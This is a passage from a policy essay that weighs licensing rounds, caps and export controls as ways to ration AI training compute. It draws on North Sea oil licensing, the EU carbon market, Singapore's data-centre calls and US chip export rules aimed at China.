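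The state can offer the surrendered area in later rounds. The Edinburgh Gazette's *Petroleum Production Licences* (1971) lists dozens of whole blocks that companies gave up on a single day under the 1964 rules.

Norway wrote its first oil licensing terms without knowing whether it had any oil. According to *First licensing terms specified* (2019), from the industrial-heritage site Industriminne, the government set them by decree because an Act would have taken too long and provisional rules would be easier to change. An AI regulator would have a similar reason to start with rules it can revise, since it doesn't know what the next models will be able to do.

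Norway's first licensing round affected who explored and how, but hardly limited the pace. Companies applied for 81 blocks, and the government licensed 78. Industriminne's *First NCS licensing round* (2017) reports that the industry minister, Karl Trasti, favoured applicants with money, experience and a willingness to contribute to the Norwegian economy. Winners had to use bases in Norway, and had to use Norwegian firms and workers wherever these were competitive on price and time.

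### Britain's trial auction

In June 1971 the British government offered about 430 offshore oil and gas blocks in its fourth licensing round. It planned to award most of them at its discretion and 15 to the highest bidders (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 22 June 1971). The experiment let people compare the two methods in the same sea in the same year.

A partnership of Shell and Esso paid £21,194,185 for 19 blocks, according to Hansard for 16 July 1973. Nearly all of that was for a single auctioned block, number 211/21. The partnership received the four blocks around it by discretionary award, for an initial payment of £35,757 in total, according to Hansard for 11 July 1973. Ministers calculated that 211/21 would have to produce about 20 million tons of oil before royalties matched the bid, while the four neighbouring blocks would have to produce 35,000 tons for royalties to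 match their initial payment.

Shell had good reason to bid high, since it had just discovered the Brent field nearby and hadn't announced it. The auction made Shell pay for what it knew, while the discretionary awards let it use the same knowledge almost for free. Hansard for 9 July 1973 records 95 applications from other companies for the blocks that Shell and Esso received through those awards in that part of the sea.

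The 15 auctioned blocks raised about £37 million. Excluding 211/21, they sold for a little over £1 million each on average. If the 267 discretionary blocks had each fetched even a tenth of that, the government would have collected about £30 million more. Kenneth Dam, an American law professor whose *The Evolution of North Sea Licensing Policy in Britain and Norway* (1974) compares the two countries' systems, thought auctions would have served the public better. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee also criticised the terms in 1973.

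But ministers wanted more than revenue. Across the round, companies promised to drill at least 224 exploration wells over six years, an investment of more than £200 million, according to Hansard for 15 March 1972. British companies also received a larger share of the discretionary territory (34.8 per cent) than of the auctioned territory (20 per cent), according to a later parliamentary answer in Hansard's *North Sea Oil*.

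The trial covered only 15 blocks and a single bid brought in more than half the money, so it can't show how much a full auction would have raised. But it does show how much a government can give away when companies know more than it does. AI developers also know more than officials about what their next model will be worth, so officials could give away a great deal in a scored round with a fixed fee.

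### Norway's policy of moderate extraction

Norway tried harder than Britain to control the pace. In a 1974 white paper, its government said it wanted moderate extraction so that oil money wouldn't overwhelm a small economy. It suggested a ceiling of about 90 million tonnes of oil and gas a year, counting gas by its energy content.

Output in 1980 was only about 50 million tonnes because companies took longer than expected to build the platforms. The ceiling had little effect. Output passed 90 million tonnes around the end of the 1980s, and by 2004 it was more than twice the old ceiling. Governments had long since stopped treating the ceiling as a limit.

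Norway was more successful at delaying exploration of its northern waters. In 1971, councils in the three northernmost counties asked the state to open the area as soon as possible, because people were leaving and the local economy was shrinking. Industriminne (2018) describes broad agreement in parliament that creating new industry in the north was a national responsibility. But the government kept the waters north of the 62nd parallel closed until 1980, partly because of a blowout on a platform further south in 1977. The first oil from the north came in 1993.

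Britain wanted oil quickly and gave up some of its power to slow production. In December 1974 the energy secretary, Eric Varley, promised not to cut output before 1982 from fields discovered by the end of 1975. Companies and their banks wanted that assurance before they spent billions on platforms. Even so, British fields produced about 80 million tonnes of oil in 1980, less than the 100 million or more that officials had forecast in 1974.

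Production permits, which are separate from licensing rounds, are the quickest method of control. Norwegian fields need permits for the amount they produce, and when oil prices collapsed in 2020 because of the pandemic, the government used these permits to cut national output within weeks. The table compares three points at which a state can act. The last column is only a rough analogy.

| What the state controls | North Sea example | How soon output changes | Closest equivalent in AI |
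|---|---|---|---|
| Opening new areas | Norway's northern waters | A decade or more | Approving chip production or data centres |
| Approving a field's development | Britain's decision on the Rosebank field | A few years | Permission for a training run |
| Output from a working field | Norway's cut in 2020 | Weeks | Limits on how companies use chips they already have |

A government that wants to respond to a dangerous model within months needs the power to limit compute under existing licences, because it can't rely on postponing the next licensing round. It has to write that power into the first licences. If it waits, it may face developers who have already borrowed money for data centres, as Varley faced the oil companies.

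### Prices, taxes and the state's own stake

Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, soon after Britain had licensed 282 blocks on cheap terms. The government then tried to recover some of the gain with a new petroleum revenue tax in 1975 and a state oil company in 1976. Norway had awarded far fewer blocks and could demand better terms in later rounds. Releasing rights slowly lets a government set later terms when it knows more, which is useful even if it doesn't want to slow development.

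Norway and Britain both took a direct share in their oil. Norway's state company, Statoil, received at least half of new licences from 1973. The British government limited its company to 51 per cent of new commercial discoveries, as Chick explains in *Property rights, economic rents, BNOC, North Sea oil*. Both countries used a "carried interest", in which private partners paid for exploration and the state paid its share only once they had found something worth developing.

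Norway earned considerably more oil revenue than Britain through direct ownership and higher taxes, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Did the U.K. Miss Out on £400 Billion Worth of Oil Revenue?*. But Norway also put public money at risk. Between 1985 and 1988, the state spent $21.4 billion (in 2014 prices) more on its oil holdings than it received from them. A public stake in a frontier model could give officials better information about its development, but it would also give the treasury a reason to favor early release.

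Britain has changed its oil taxes often. It added a 10 per cent surcharge on profits in 2002, which World Oil (2002) expected to discourage activity, and the total rate has since reached 78 per cent. Norway's rate has also been 78 per cent, but since 1992. The trade publisher PE Media Network contrasts Norway's long-term certainty with British policy that changes from government to government.

The effect of tax is hard to separate from that of the oil price. British independent companies won 61 per cent of the acreage in the country's 12th round but 25 per cent in the 14th, after the government removed a tax relief on exploration. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie attributed most of the change to low oil prices, heavy spending on existing projects and investors' lack of interest, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Look Beyond Mature Areas*. If that is right, a tax term that looks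 strong may matter less than what companies can earn, which is consistent with the small delays calculated earlier for a compute tax.

Issuing more licences couldn't make up for poor prospects either. In the first awards of the 28th round in 2014, Britain licensed 252 blocks and got commitments for ten new wells, only six of them firm, according to Oilfield Technology's *How successful was the UK 28th licensing round?* In 1972 it received commitments for at least 224 wells on 282 blocks, about 20 times as many per block. The 28th round eventually produced 175 licences, which the regulator's chief executive called "just a start", according to Hart Energy's *Britain awards 41 North Sea drilling licenses*.

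In 1971, companies competed for blocks near large discoveries, but by 2014 the government was trying to attract anyone who would explore. An AI licensing round with too few applicants would have the same weakness.

### Britain's halt on new licences

British policy on oil and gas licensing rounds has reversed in three years. In November 2023 a Conservative government introduced a bill that would have required a round every year (UK government, *New annual oil and gas licensing rounds to boost UK economy* (2023)). Its Labour successor stopped inviting applications. On 4 November 2026, the government introduced a bill that would remove the regulator's power to license exploration for new fields. The Conservatives and Reform UK promise to overturn the ban, according to City AM's *King's Speech*.

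Production will continue under existing licences. The regulator, the North Sea Transition Authority (NSTA), can still extend these licences, and companies can transfer them. According to Travers Smith's *The Energy Independence Bill* (2026), the government approved the Jackdaw gas field on the grounds that it already had a licence. A decision on Rosebank, a large undeveloped oil field, is still pending. A court overturned its first approval in 2025, but its developers have already spent more than £2 billion.

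The bill would also create "transitional energy certificates", which would let companies drill beside existing fields if they connect the wells to existing equipment. The government expects these to yield another 60 million barrels of oil equivalent by 2055. The Independent's *UK Government to allow oil and gas extraction* reports an estimate of 45 million barrels from Mark Campanale of the research group Carbon Tracker, which is less than three weeks of British energy use. Travers Smith expects disputes over whether a particular deposit belongs to an existing field. A regulator that banned new AI models but allowed improvements to old ones would face the same kind of dispute.

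The ban will probably affect output slowly. The NSTA told members of Parliament that most of the oil and gas that companies still expect to extract is in areas already licensed, according to UA.News' *UK Parliament receives bill to ban new North Sea licenses*. Before the ban, output in 2025 was already 75 per cent below its peaks in 1999 for oil and 2000 for gas, according to government figures in news.at's *London will neue Öl- und Gasfelder in der Nordsee verbieten*.

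AI licences could borrow several features from oil licensing, including work programmes, surrender and the use of later rounds to improve the terms. The value of waiting is less certain for AI. Oil that Norway left in the ground was still there ten years later, and nobody else could extract it without permission. If a government withholds a training licence, a developer abroad may build a similar model, and better algorithms may let someone at home build one with too little compute to need a licence. The state can also shut down a harmful oil field, but it can't recall a model once people have copied its weights.

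### A carbon cap that was too loose

The EU's carbon market limits total emissions directly, so it looks like a stronger control than licensing exploration. It opened in 2005 with a three-year trial. Governments gave power stations and factories most of their permits for free, based on emissions forecasts that were too high. When the first audited emissions figures came out in spring 2006, the permit price fell within weeks from about 30 euros a tonne to less than half that. Companies couldn't save their permits for the next phase, so by the end of 2007 they were worth almost nothing.

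The second phase let companies save permits, and they built up a surplus when the recession that began in 2008 reduced industrial output and emissions but the cap stayed the same. By 2013 companies held about 2 billion spare permits, enough for roughly a year of emissions, and the price had fallen below 5 euros.

The EU first postponed the sale of 900 million permits. In 2019 it started a reserve that automatically withholds permits when too many are in circulation. While the surplus is well above 833 million, the reserve takes in 24 per cent of it each year, so a surplus of 1.5 billion would remove 360 million permits from the next year's auctions. The EU also cancels permits if the reserve grows too large. It has made the cap fall faster too, from 1.74 per cent of a fixed baseline each year before 2021 to 4.3 per cent from 2024. The permit price reached about 100 euros in early 2023.

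Covered emissions have fallen by about 47 per cent since 2005, which Christoph cites in support of his compute permits. But cheaper renewable energy, other climate laws and the recession also contributed to the fall. To isolate the market's effect, researchers have to estimate what companies would have emitted without it.

- Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The EU ETS Reduced CO2 Emissions Despite Low Prices*, compared sectors inside and outside the market and estimated a saving of about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016. Other EU rules also covered the sectors outside it, so the true saving may be larger.
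- Green (2021), in *Does carbon pricing reduce emissions?*, reviewed 37 studies of carbon pricing around the world and was more sceptical. The studies of the EU market put the reduction at between zero and 1.5 per cent a year.
- Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, combined 80 evaluations of 21 carbon-pricing schemes. They found that most schemes cut emissions by between 5 and 21 per cent, or 4 to 15 per cent after correcting for bias in the research.

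If the top of Green's range applied every year from 2005 to 2023, the market would have cut emissions by about 24 per cent, or half of the total fall. At the bottom of the range, it would not have cut them at all. These studies mostly cover years when permits were cheap. Technology Networks' *Carbon pricing works, meta-review finds* reports a warning from the 2024 review's lead author that the review doesn't include the recent rise in prices. The market may well have done more since then. The Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics reports research that found larger reductions as the cap tightened.

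The cap did reduce emissions, but for years it wasn't the main limit on them. Hauck, Noisten and colleagues (2026) say that, in standard economic terms, the market has met its targets at limited cost. A government could meet a target for total training compute just as easily by setting the cap above what developers would have used anyway.

### Why a loose compute cap would be harder to repair

Demand for compute is harder to forecast than emissions. If a regulator sets its cap expecting demand to grow fivefold a year and it grows only threefold, after two years the cap will be almost three times what developers want. By comparison, the EU took about five years to build up a surplus of carbon allowances worth one year of emissions, during the worst recession in decades.

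A reserve like the EU's would also work too slowly if developers could save their permits. Suppose they hold 100 spare permits and the regulator reduces the surplus by 24 per cent over a year, leaving 76. If training meanwhile becomes three times as efficient, those 76 permits are as useful as 228 were at the start. To keep up, an AI regulator would need permits that expire or cover less compute over time.

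Expectations could also affect carbon emissions and AI training in opposite ways. According to the Grantham Research Institute, emissions kept falling when carbon permits were cheap because companies expected prices to rise later. A power station lasts for decades, so its owner considers future carbon prices before building it. But a training run takes months, so a developer that expects a tighter cap next year has a reason to train its biggest model now.

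The EU could also make up for excess emissions in one year by allowing fewer later. A compute regulator can't do this, because if a loose cap lets someone train a dangerous model in 2028, a stricter cap in 2030 can slow down the next model but can't remove the existing one. This is a reason to start with a tight cap and loosen it, although that would restrict developers needlessly if the danger turned out to be small.

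### Singapore's calls for data centres

Singapore has come closest to running licensing rounds for compute. It has little land and imports almost all its energy, and in 2019 it stopped approving new data centres. In 2022 it opened a pilot call for applications, and in 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts of capacity, somewhat more than the 60 it had planned. The winners were Equinix, Microsoft, GDS Holdings and a joint venture between AirTrunk and ByteDance, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's second data centre call for application*.

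The second call opened on 1 December 2025 and offered at least 200 megawatts. One efficiency requirement, according to the law firm Withers, is that a site use at most 1.25 units of electricity for every unit that reaches its computing equipment, which leaves 0.25 for cooling and everything else. The government also judged applicants on how they would add to the economy, strengthen Singapore's position in AI, and use green energy.

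The government received more than 20 proposals. On 21 August 2026 it provisionally awarded 50 megawatts each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026). All four promised to exceed the minimum environmental standards and to get at least half their power from green sources. They will build on Jurong Island, where a state agency is developing a low-carbon site. Officials will consider whether to hold another call in 18 to 24 months.

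Singapore had at least five applicants for every award, so it got the competition that Britain lacked in 2014. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons says the call shows that capacity in Singapore "comes with real obligations". But the winners have only made promises so far, and some of the green energy would come from fuels that are still expensive and scarce, such as low-carbon hydrogen.

The first call has been slow to produce working data centres. DayOne, formerly the international business of GDS, has broken ground on a 20-megawatt site, with the first phase due in 2026 (News Hub Asia, *Singapore's DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore*), about four years after the call opened. A government could therefore use such rounds to influence where and how companies build, but not to react to a new model.

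Singapore controlled its own pace of construction, since companies could not build there without its approval. But during and after the pause, operators built many large data centres just across the border in Johor, Malaysia, where they could still serve customers in Singapore. The pause saved Singapore's land and electricity, as intended, but it would not have worked as a limit on the region's total compute.

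The awards are also too small to determine who trains frontier models. At the power use given earlier, 50 megawatts can run at most 40,000 H100 chips, while OpenAI may have used more than 100,000 chips to train Astra. The published criteria don't distinguish a training run from a bank's payment system. Singapore is good evidence that a government can ration data centers and attract strong promises on energy, but it hasn't tried to ration the computing done in them.

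### Supercomputer time by application

Public supercomputing centres do limit how much computing time each project gets. The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme holds a yearly competition for up to 60 per cent of the available time on supercomputers at the department's Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories. Outside scientists judge the proposed research, and laboratory staff check whether the applicants' software can make good use of such a large machine. Winners receive a fixed number of computing hours for a year and can have their projects renewed for up to three years in total.

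The hours expire, and a project that uses very little of its allocation by certain dates can lose part of the remainder to other projects. This works like surrendering an oil block but is much easier to enforce. The laboratory owns the machine, so nobody has to search for hidden chips or trust a company's accounts. Its software records every job and can give a project lower priority once its hours run out.

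INCITE also shows how a panel can compare very different projects, such as a climate model and a simulation of a fusion reactor. The reviewers judge how good the science is, and the programme expects most results to be public. They don't have to estimate the chance that a project will harm someone, which is the hardest part of scoring an AI developer. A poor decision usually just delays a scientist's work by a year.

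Applications close around the middle of the year and the hours become available in January. Most scientific researchers can wait six months, but an AI developer's plans may be out of date by then.

The programme can set the pace of a project only if the applicant has no other source of compute. Few university scientists can afford a comparable machine, so those rejected usually have to wait or run a smaller calculation. A rejected frontier developer would use its own data centre instead. A government could offer public compute to safety researchers and small companies and attach conditions to it, but this would have little effect on the largest developers. It could control their pace through application rounds only if it owned a large share of the leading chips, as in the compute reserve that Sastry and colleagues describe, or had legal control over the chips that developers own.

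## Can allocation hold across borders? Evidence from chip export licences

The United States has legal control over many chips it doesn't own, including chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which foreigners may buy advanced AI chips, and since November 2026 it has also claimed a say over who may rent them. This is the largest scheme for allocating AI compute by licence. It aims to keep compute from rivals, chiefly China, and doesn't limit what American developers train at home. But under it, the government has tried several of the tools described so far, including quotas, approved buyers and a share of revenue.

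### A worldwide quota that nobody enforced

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could get chips with few restrictions. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none, and every other country had a quota.

The quotas were set in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A middle-tier country could import 790 million TPP by the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and could double that by signing a security agreement with the United States. Orders below about 1,700 H100s didn't count toward the quota.

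Approved buyers could exceed the quotas. A cloud company from a top-tier country qualified if it met security standards, kept at least 75 per cent of its AI compute in top-tier countries and put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million chips could place up to 250,000 in the middle tier, with no more than 70,000 in a single country such as India. The rule would have influenced where companies built without restricting what they trained. It also restricted exports of the weights of powerful models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists that control among the parts the government has since removed.

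The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody knows whether the quotas would have worked. It formally repealed the rule in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the government had no replacement in the intervening eighteen months.

In March 2026 the Commerce Department circulated a draft rule whose conditions rose with the size of the order. According to press reports at the time, small orders would have had a quick review, while orders of about 200,000 chips or more would have needed promises from the buyer's government on security and investment in American AI. The department withdrew the draft that month.

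### A share of the revenue from China

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain weaker chips sold in China, in return for export licences. This is a royalty on chip sales rather than on AI services. It was legally awkward because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids charging for licence applications.

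The next version collected the government's share through an import tariff instead of a charge on exports. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent. The following month, he imposed a 25 per cent tariff on such chips when they enter the United States. Chips bound for China incur the tariff because they come from Taiwan and the licence terms require a laboratory in the United States to test them before they go to China. The terms also limit sales to China to half the volume of the same product sold to American customers.

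These licences come closer than anything else in force to combining a quantity, a condition and a price. But the price doesn't depend on risk, so a Chinese hospital would pay the same 25 per cent as a company that wanted to build cyberweapons. Taking a quarter of the revenue doesn't reduce any threat the chips pose to national security, and it gives the government a financial incentive to approve sales, since $10 billion of them would bring the Treasury $2.5 billion.

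According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, China has in effect blocked H200 imports to push its companies towards domestic chips, although many H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong warehouses. A tax attached to an export licence can't raise money or change anyone's behaviour if the buyer's government blocks the sale.

### The rule on rented compute

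Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that large cloud companies were investing over $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Much of it was for Chinese customers with contracts of five to seven years. Carnegie described these arrangements as perfectly legal, even when the data centres are in the United States.

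Six months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted them. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November and in force from 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives a significant volume of compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. If a data centre starts serving such customers after buying its chips, its owner needs a licence at that point.

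The threshold is 12 million TPP, counted across linked data centres, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. At the speed assumed earlier, they would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, so a company below the threshold couldn't train a frontier model, although it could run several copies of one.

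Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The deadline is 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026; SI, or "Super Intelligence", is what the US government now calls AI). BIS will judge applications case by case. ChinaTalk notes that the rule doesn't state what BIS will consider, whereas applicants in a licensing round with published weights know the criteria they are competing on.

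The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video on a social media site. This exemption is harder to police than the threshold because BIS has to know what the chips are used for. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If BIS accepted that most of this company's work was recommendation, much of the largest site's capacity could be exempt.

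BIS now also requires a licence for any advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they report their shipments. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter chip controls.

### Export packages and country deals

On the day it released the rule, the Commerce Department announced which companies it would help to sell AI abroad. Its export programme received 78 applications between 1 April and 30 June. It chose 33 groups, led by 19 companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Each group offers a package of hardware, models and software applications. The government will promote the packages, but the groups still have to find buyers.

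*Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (Stan, 2026) reports that one benefit of selection is a faster review of export licences. The scheme has dated applications and a limited group of winners, so it resembles a licensing round in which the prize is a place near the front of the queue. That place is worth more when the ordinary queue is slower, so a government that rations speed has less reason to hire more licensing staff.

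Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. A better test of the programme would be whether the chosen groups sell to countries or on security terms that they would otherwise have avoided, but it is too early to tell. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply with a single overseas deal instead of a complete package.

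The largest allocations come from direct bargaining between governments. In November, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) announced an agreement to export tens of billions of dollars of chips to Qatar. Qatar's basic quota under the Diffusion Rule would have been 50,000 H100s, worth about $1.5 billion at an assumed $30,000 each, though approved buyers could have added to that. A country's allowance now depends mostly on what its government can negotiate.

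### How much got through

The Institute for Progress estimates that rented chips abroad provide nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times. ChinaTalk puts the rented share at about a fifth of all compute but a third of the compute in clusters large enough for frontier training, equal to about 1.2 million H100s. These figures are rough. In April, before it built a new model, ChinaTalk estimated that more than a third of all Chinese compute was rented. Even the lower estimates mean that a large part of China's supply bypassed the restrictions on sales.

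Chinese developers also seem to use this compute for their best work. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese developers trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled.

Epoch AI tracks overseas compute at sites linked to Chinese tenants, and about 94 per cent of it is at three sites in Johor. Operators expanded there during and after Singapore's pause on new data centres. The pause, which limited electricity use in Singapore, therefore helped to increase the capacity that the US government now wants to control.

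Smuggling is harder to trace because it often runs through companies that look legitimate. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, which reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and at one point planned to rent 68 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia. At the earlier estimate of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, 68 megawatts could power at most about 55,000.

Slow licensing can restrict supply as much as refusal does. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have nearly doubled the pool of rented chips. BIS returned the applications without approving or rejecting them. ChinaTalk says licences have taken much longer to process in recent years, and BIS expects the new rule to bring about a hundred more applications a year.

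The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightens the checks on chip factories. The rule has already affected products that have little to do with AI training. TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to Chinese companies, including the phone maker Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. Companies facing a vague rule and a heavy penalty often stop more trade than the rule requires.

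There are early signs of delay in Chinese AI too. VOA reports that Zhipu's next flagship model, due in November, may slip to early 2027 or later, and that Moonshot, which has a major release every six months, could take more than a year between releases if it lost all its overseas compute. These reports rely on unnamed sources. The rule also may not explain all of Zhipu's delay, because it had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported that Zhipu was behind schedule.

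### Terms that keep changing

The rented-compute rule is the latest of many changes. The Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted these chips in October 2022, strengthened the controls a year later and then amended those changes. The table leaves out the withdrawn draft of March 2026.

| Date | Change | Effect on foreign buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad limits on AI chips for China | Tighter |
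| October 2023 | More chips covered, and Chinese-owned companies elsewhere | Tighter |
| Spring 2024 | Corrections to the 2023 rules | Mixed |
| December 2024 | New limits on chips and advanced memory | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule and checks on chip factories | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licence needed to sell Nvidia's H20 to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | No enforcement of the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
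| August 2025 | H20 sales allowed for 15 per cent of revenue | Looser |
| January 2026 | H200 sales allowed with a 25 per cent tariff | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on rented compute, and licences for five more countries | Tighter |

That is a change about every five months, while the Chinese rental contracts run for five to seven years. BIS also claims that some of those contracts were never legal. Its October 2023 rule barred exports of chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, and BIS now interprets this as covering rented compute, according to the *Toaster* article. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity as a service was outside its rules, so a company that followed the guidance could still be accused of breaking them. BIS had also asked Congress for a law giving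 it power over rented compute, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power.

This matters for any scheme that sells long licences. Suppose a licence would earn a developer $1 billion a year for five years, and each year the government might cancel it for good before the developer earns that year's income. If the yearly chance of cancellation is p, the expected income in billions is

(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + (1 − p)³ + (1 − p)⁴ + (1 − p)⁵

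A 10 per cent chance of cancellation reduces the licence's value from $5 billion to about $3.7 billion, and a 30 per cent chance reduces it to $1.9 billion. Bids would fall, and the developer with the best political connections might win because it would expect a lower chance of cancellation than its rivals. The risk would also worry lenders. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns them that licensing problems can reduce a data centre's revenue and the value of the equipment that secures its loans.

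Part of the instability comes from using chips as a bargaining tool in foreign policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a US choice between making deals with China and firm enforcement, and predicts something in between. A domestic scheme based on a statute should be steadier, but the government would still need the power to cut compute under existing licences, so it couldn't promise that nothing would change.

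It could instead list in the licence the events that allow it to cut compute, and compensate holders if it cuts for any other reason. It could also keep the licences short, since a licence for one training run doesn't have to last five years. Investors in data centres would still bear the risk that later licences never came, but they could rent the same chips to customers who don't need a licence.

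### Would China catch up?

The main objection to rationing compute in one country is that developers elsewhere will continue. US House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that the US can't have a moratorium without losing its edge over China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Amodei accepts a weaker form of the objection. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

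ChinaTalk estimated in December that that lead was six to seven months, relying mainly on Epoch AI, which compares the release dates of Chinese and American models with similar capabilities. ChinaTalk's author suspects the true lead is about two months longer, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

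ChinaTalk also estimates that the American lead would be 13 to 14 months if China couldn't follow American work. This estimate builds on a calculation by the Institute for Progress, which finds that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation. ChinaTalk thinks they gain a little more from techniques that American companies have already tested and from datasets that become cheaper after a few months.

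A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds about three and a quarter months to the United States' 13-month lead if they all count equally. The 15 per cent cap on capabilities research would cut the example company's research compute by a factor of 4.3, or 2.1 doublings. As a rough estimate, if the United States alone applied the cap to all its leading developers, its lead would eventually shrink by nearly seven months, to about six.

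The remaining US lead depends on how much China gains by following. The United States stays about three months ahead if China still recovers half of whatever lead remains, but loses its lead if China always recovers 6.5 months. The first assumption is more plausible, because a smaller lead leaves less to copy. ChinaTalk also expects limits on compute to shrink the US lead but not eliminate it. The remaining lead would be small, though, and there is little evidence on distillation.

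Delaying model releases puts the American lead at less risk than cutting compute does. If American companies kept each model private for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months to learn from it. The delay would do little to slow research inside the American companies.

Sceptics reply that Chinese developers need less compute than these calculations assume. DeepSeek has trained strong models with a fraction of the compute its American rivals use, and Moonshot says its Kimi K3 improved because of a new design, not distillation. In June, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, and the head of Zhipu replied that it wouldn't take that long. ChinaTalk argues that American companies can run more experiments, so they should find at least as many efficient methods. That is probably right on average, but a single unexpected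 discovery in China could move its developers ahead by several months.

Stricter chip controls might give the United States more room to slow down. ChinaTalk estimates that stopping an extra 10 per cent of China's rented compute would delay its frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The share that the new rule stops is roughly

share covered × (1 − share approved) × (1 − share that leaks)

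If the rule covers 95 per cent of rented compute, BIS approves a fifth of that and 30 per cent of the rest leaks through intermediaries, the rule stops 53 per cent of all rented compute and causes a delay of five to six months. If a generous exemption for recommender systems cut coverage to 60 per cent, the rule would stop 34 per cent and cause a delay of three to four months. The effect on capabilities would be smaller, since Chinese developers could still copy American models.

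A larger lead may not persuade Americans to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, people could keep arguing that the US should get ahead first, however large its lead. A licensing law could fix this by stating in advance that its limits apply while the lead is at least, say, four months, and by naming who measures it. An independent body would then have to estimate the lead, which is difficult because public release dates don't fully show it.

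### What a coalition would need

An American licensing scheme would be harder to escape by moving abroad than most national regulation, because a developer that moved would still want American-designed chips, and BIS could block their export. This would work only while no other country could supply comparable chips, and only if the licensing law and the export rules matched.

Allocation wouldn't hold across borders under the present rules. If Congress required a licence for large training runs inside the United States, an American company could ship chips to its own data centre in Malaysia and train there, because the November rule exempts American companies from the new licence for that country. ChinaTalk notes that the rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. To close both gaps, the law would have to apply to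 developers based on who controls them, wherever their chips are. BIS already uses this test for Chinese companies abroad.

The countries that make the chips would also have to take part. Taiwan and the Netherlands matter most, for the reasons given at the start, and South Korea makes much of the advanced memory. The United States has often imposed its rules on products made with American technology without waiting for other countries to agree, but this can harm companies in friendly countries. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli chip designers can't qualify for automatic authorisation under the November rule and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

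The countries that host data centres are harder to bring into a coalition because the list of hosts could keep changing. Hindustan Times cites an analyst who thinks middlemen may lease compute in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. If they do, and the United States relies on threats alone, it would have to keep finding the next country to threaten. A coalition could also pay hosts a share of its auction revenue. Suppose a country could earn $500 million by hosting an unlicensed training run, has a one-in-two chance of being caught, and would then lose payments of $300 million a year for five years. Its expected loss is $750 million, so it does better by refusing the run. If it expected the coalition to collapse after two years, its expected loss would be only $300 million, and it would do better by hosting the run.

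Members would also need a common way of counting compute, audits they all trusted and an agreed division of the licences. Separate deals such as Qatar's would make that division harder to defend, because every country would hold out for a better deal.

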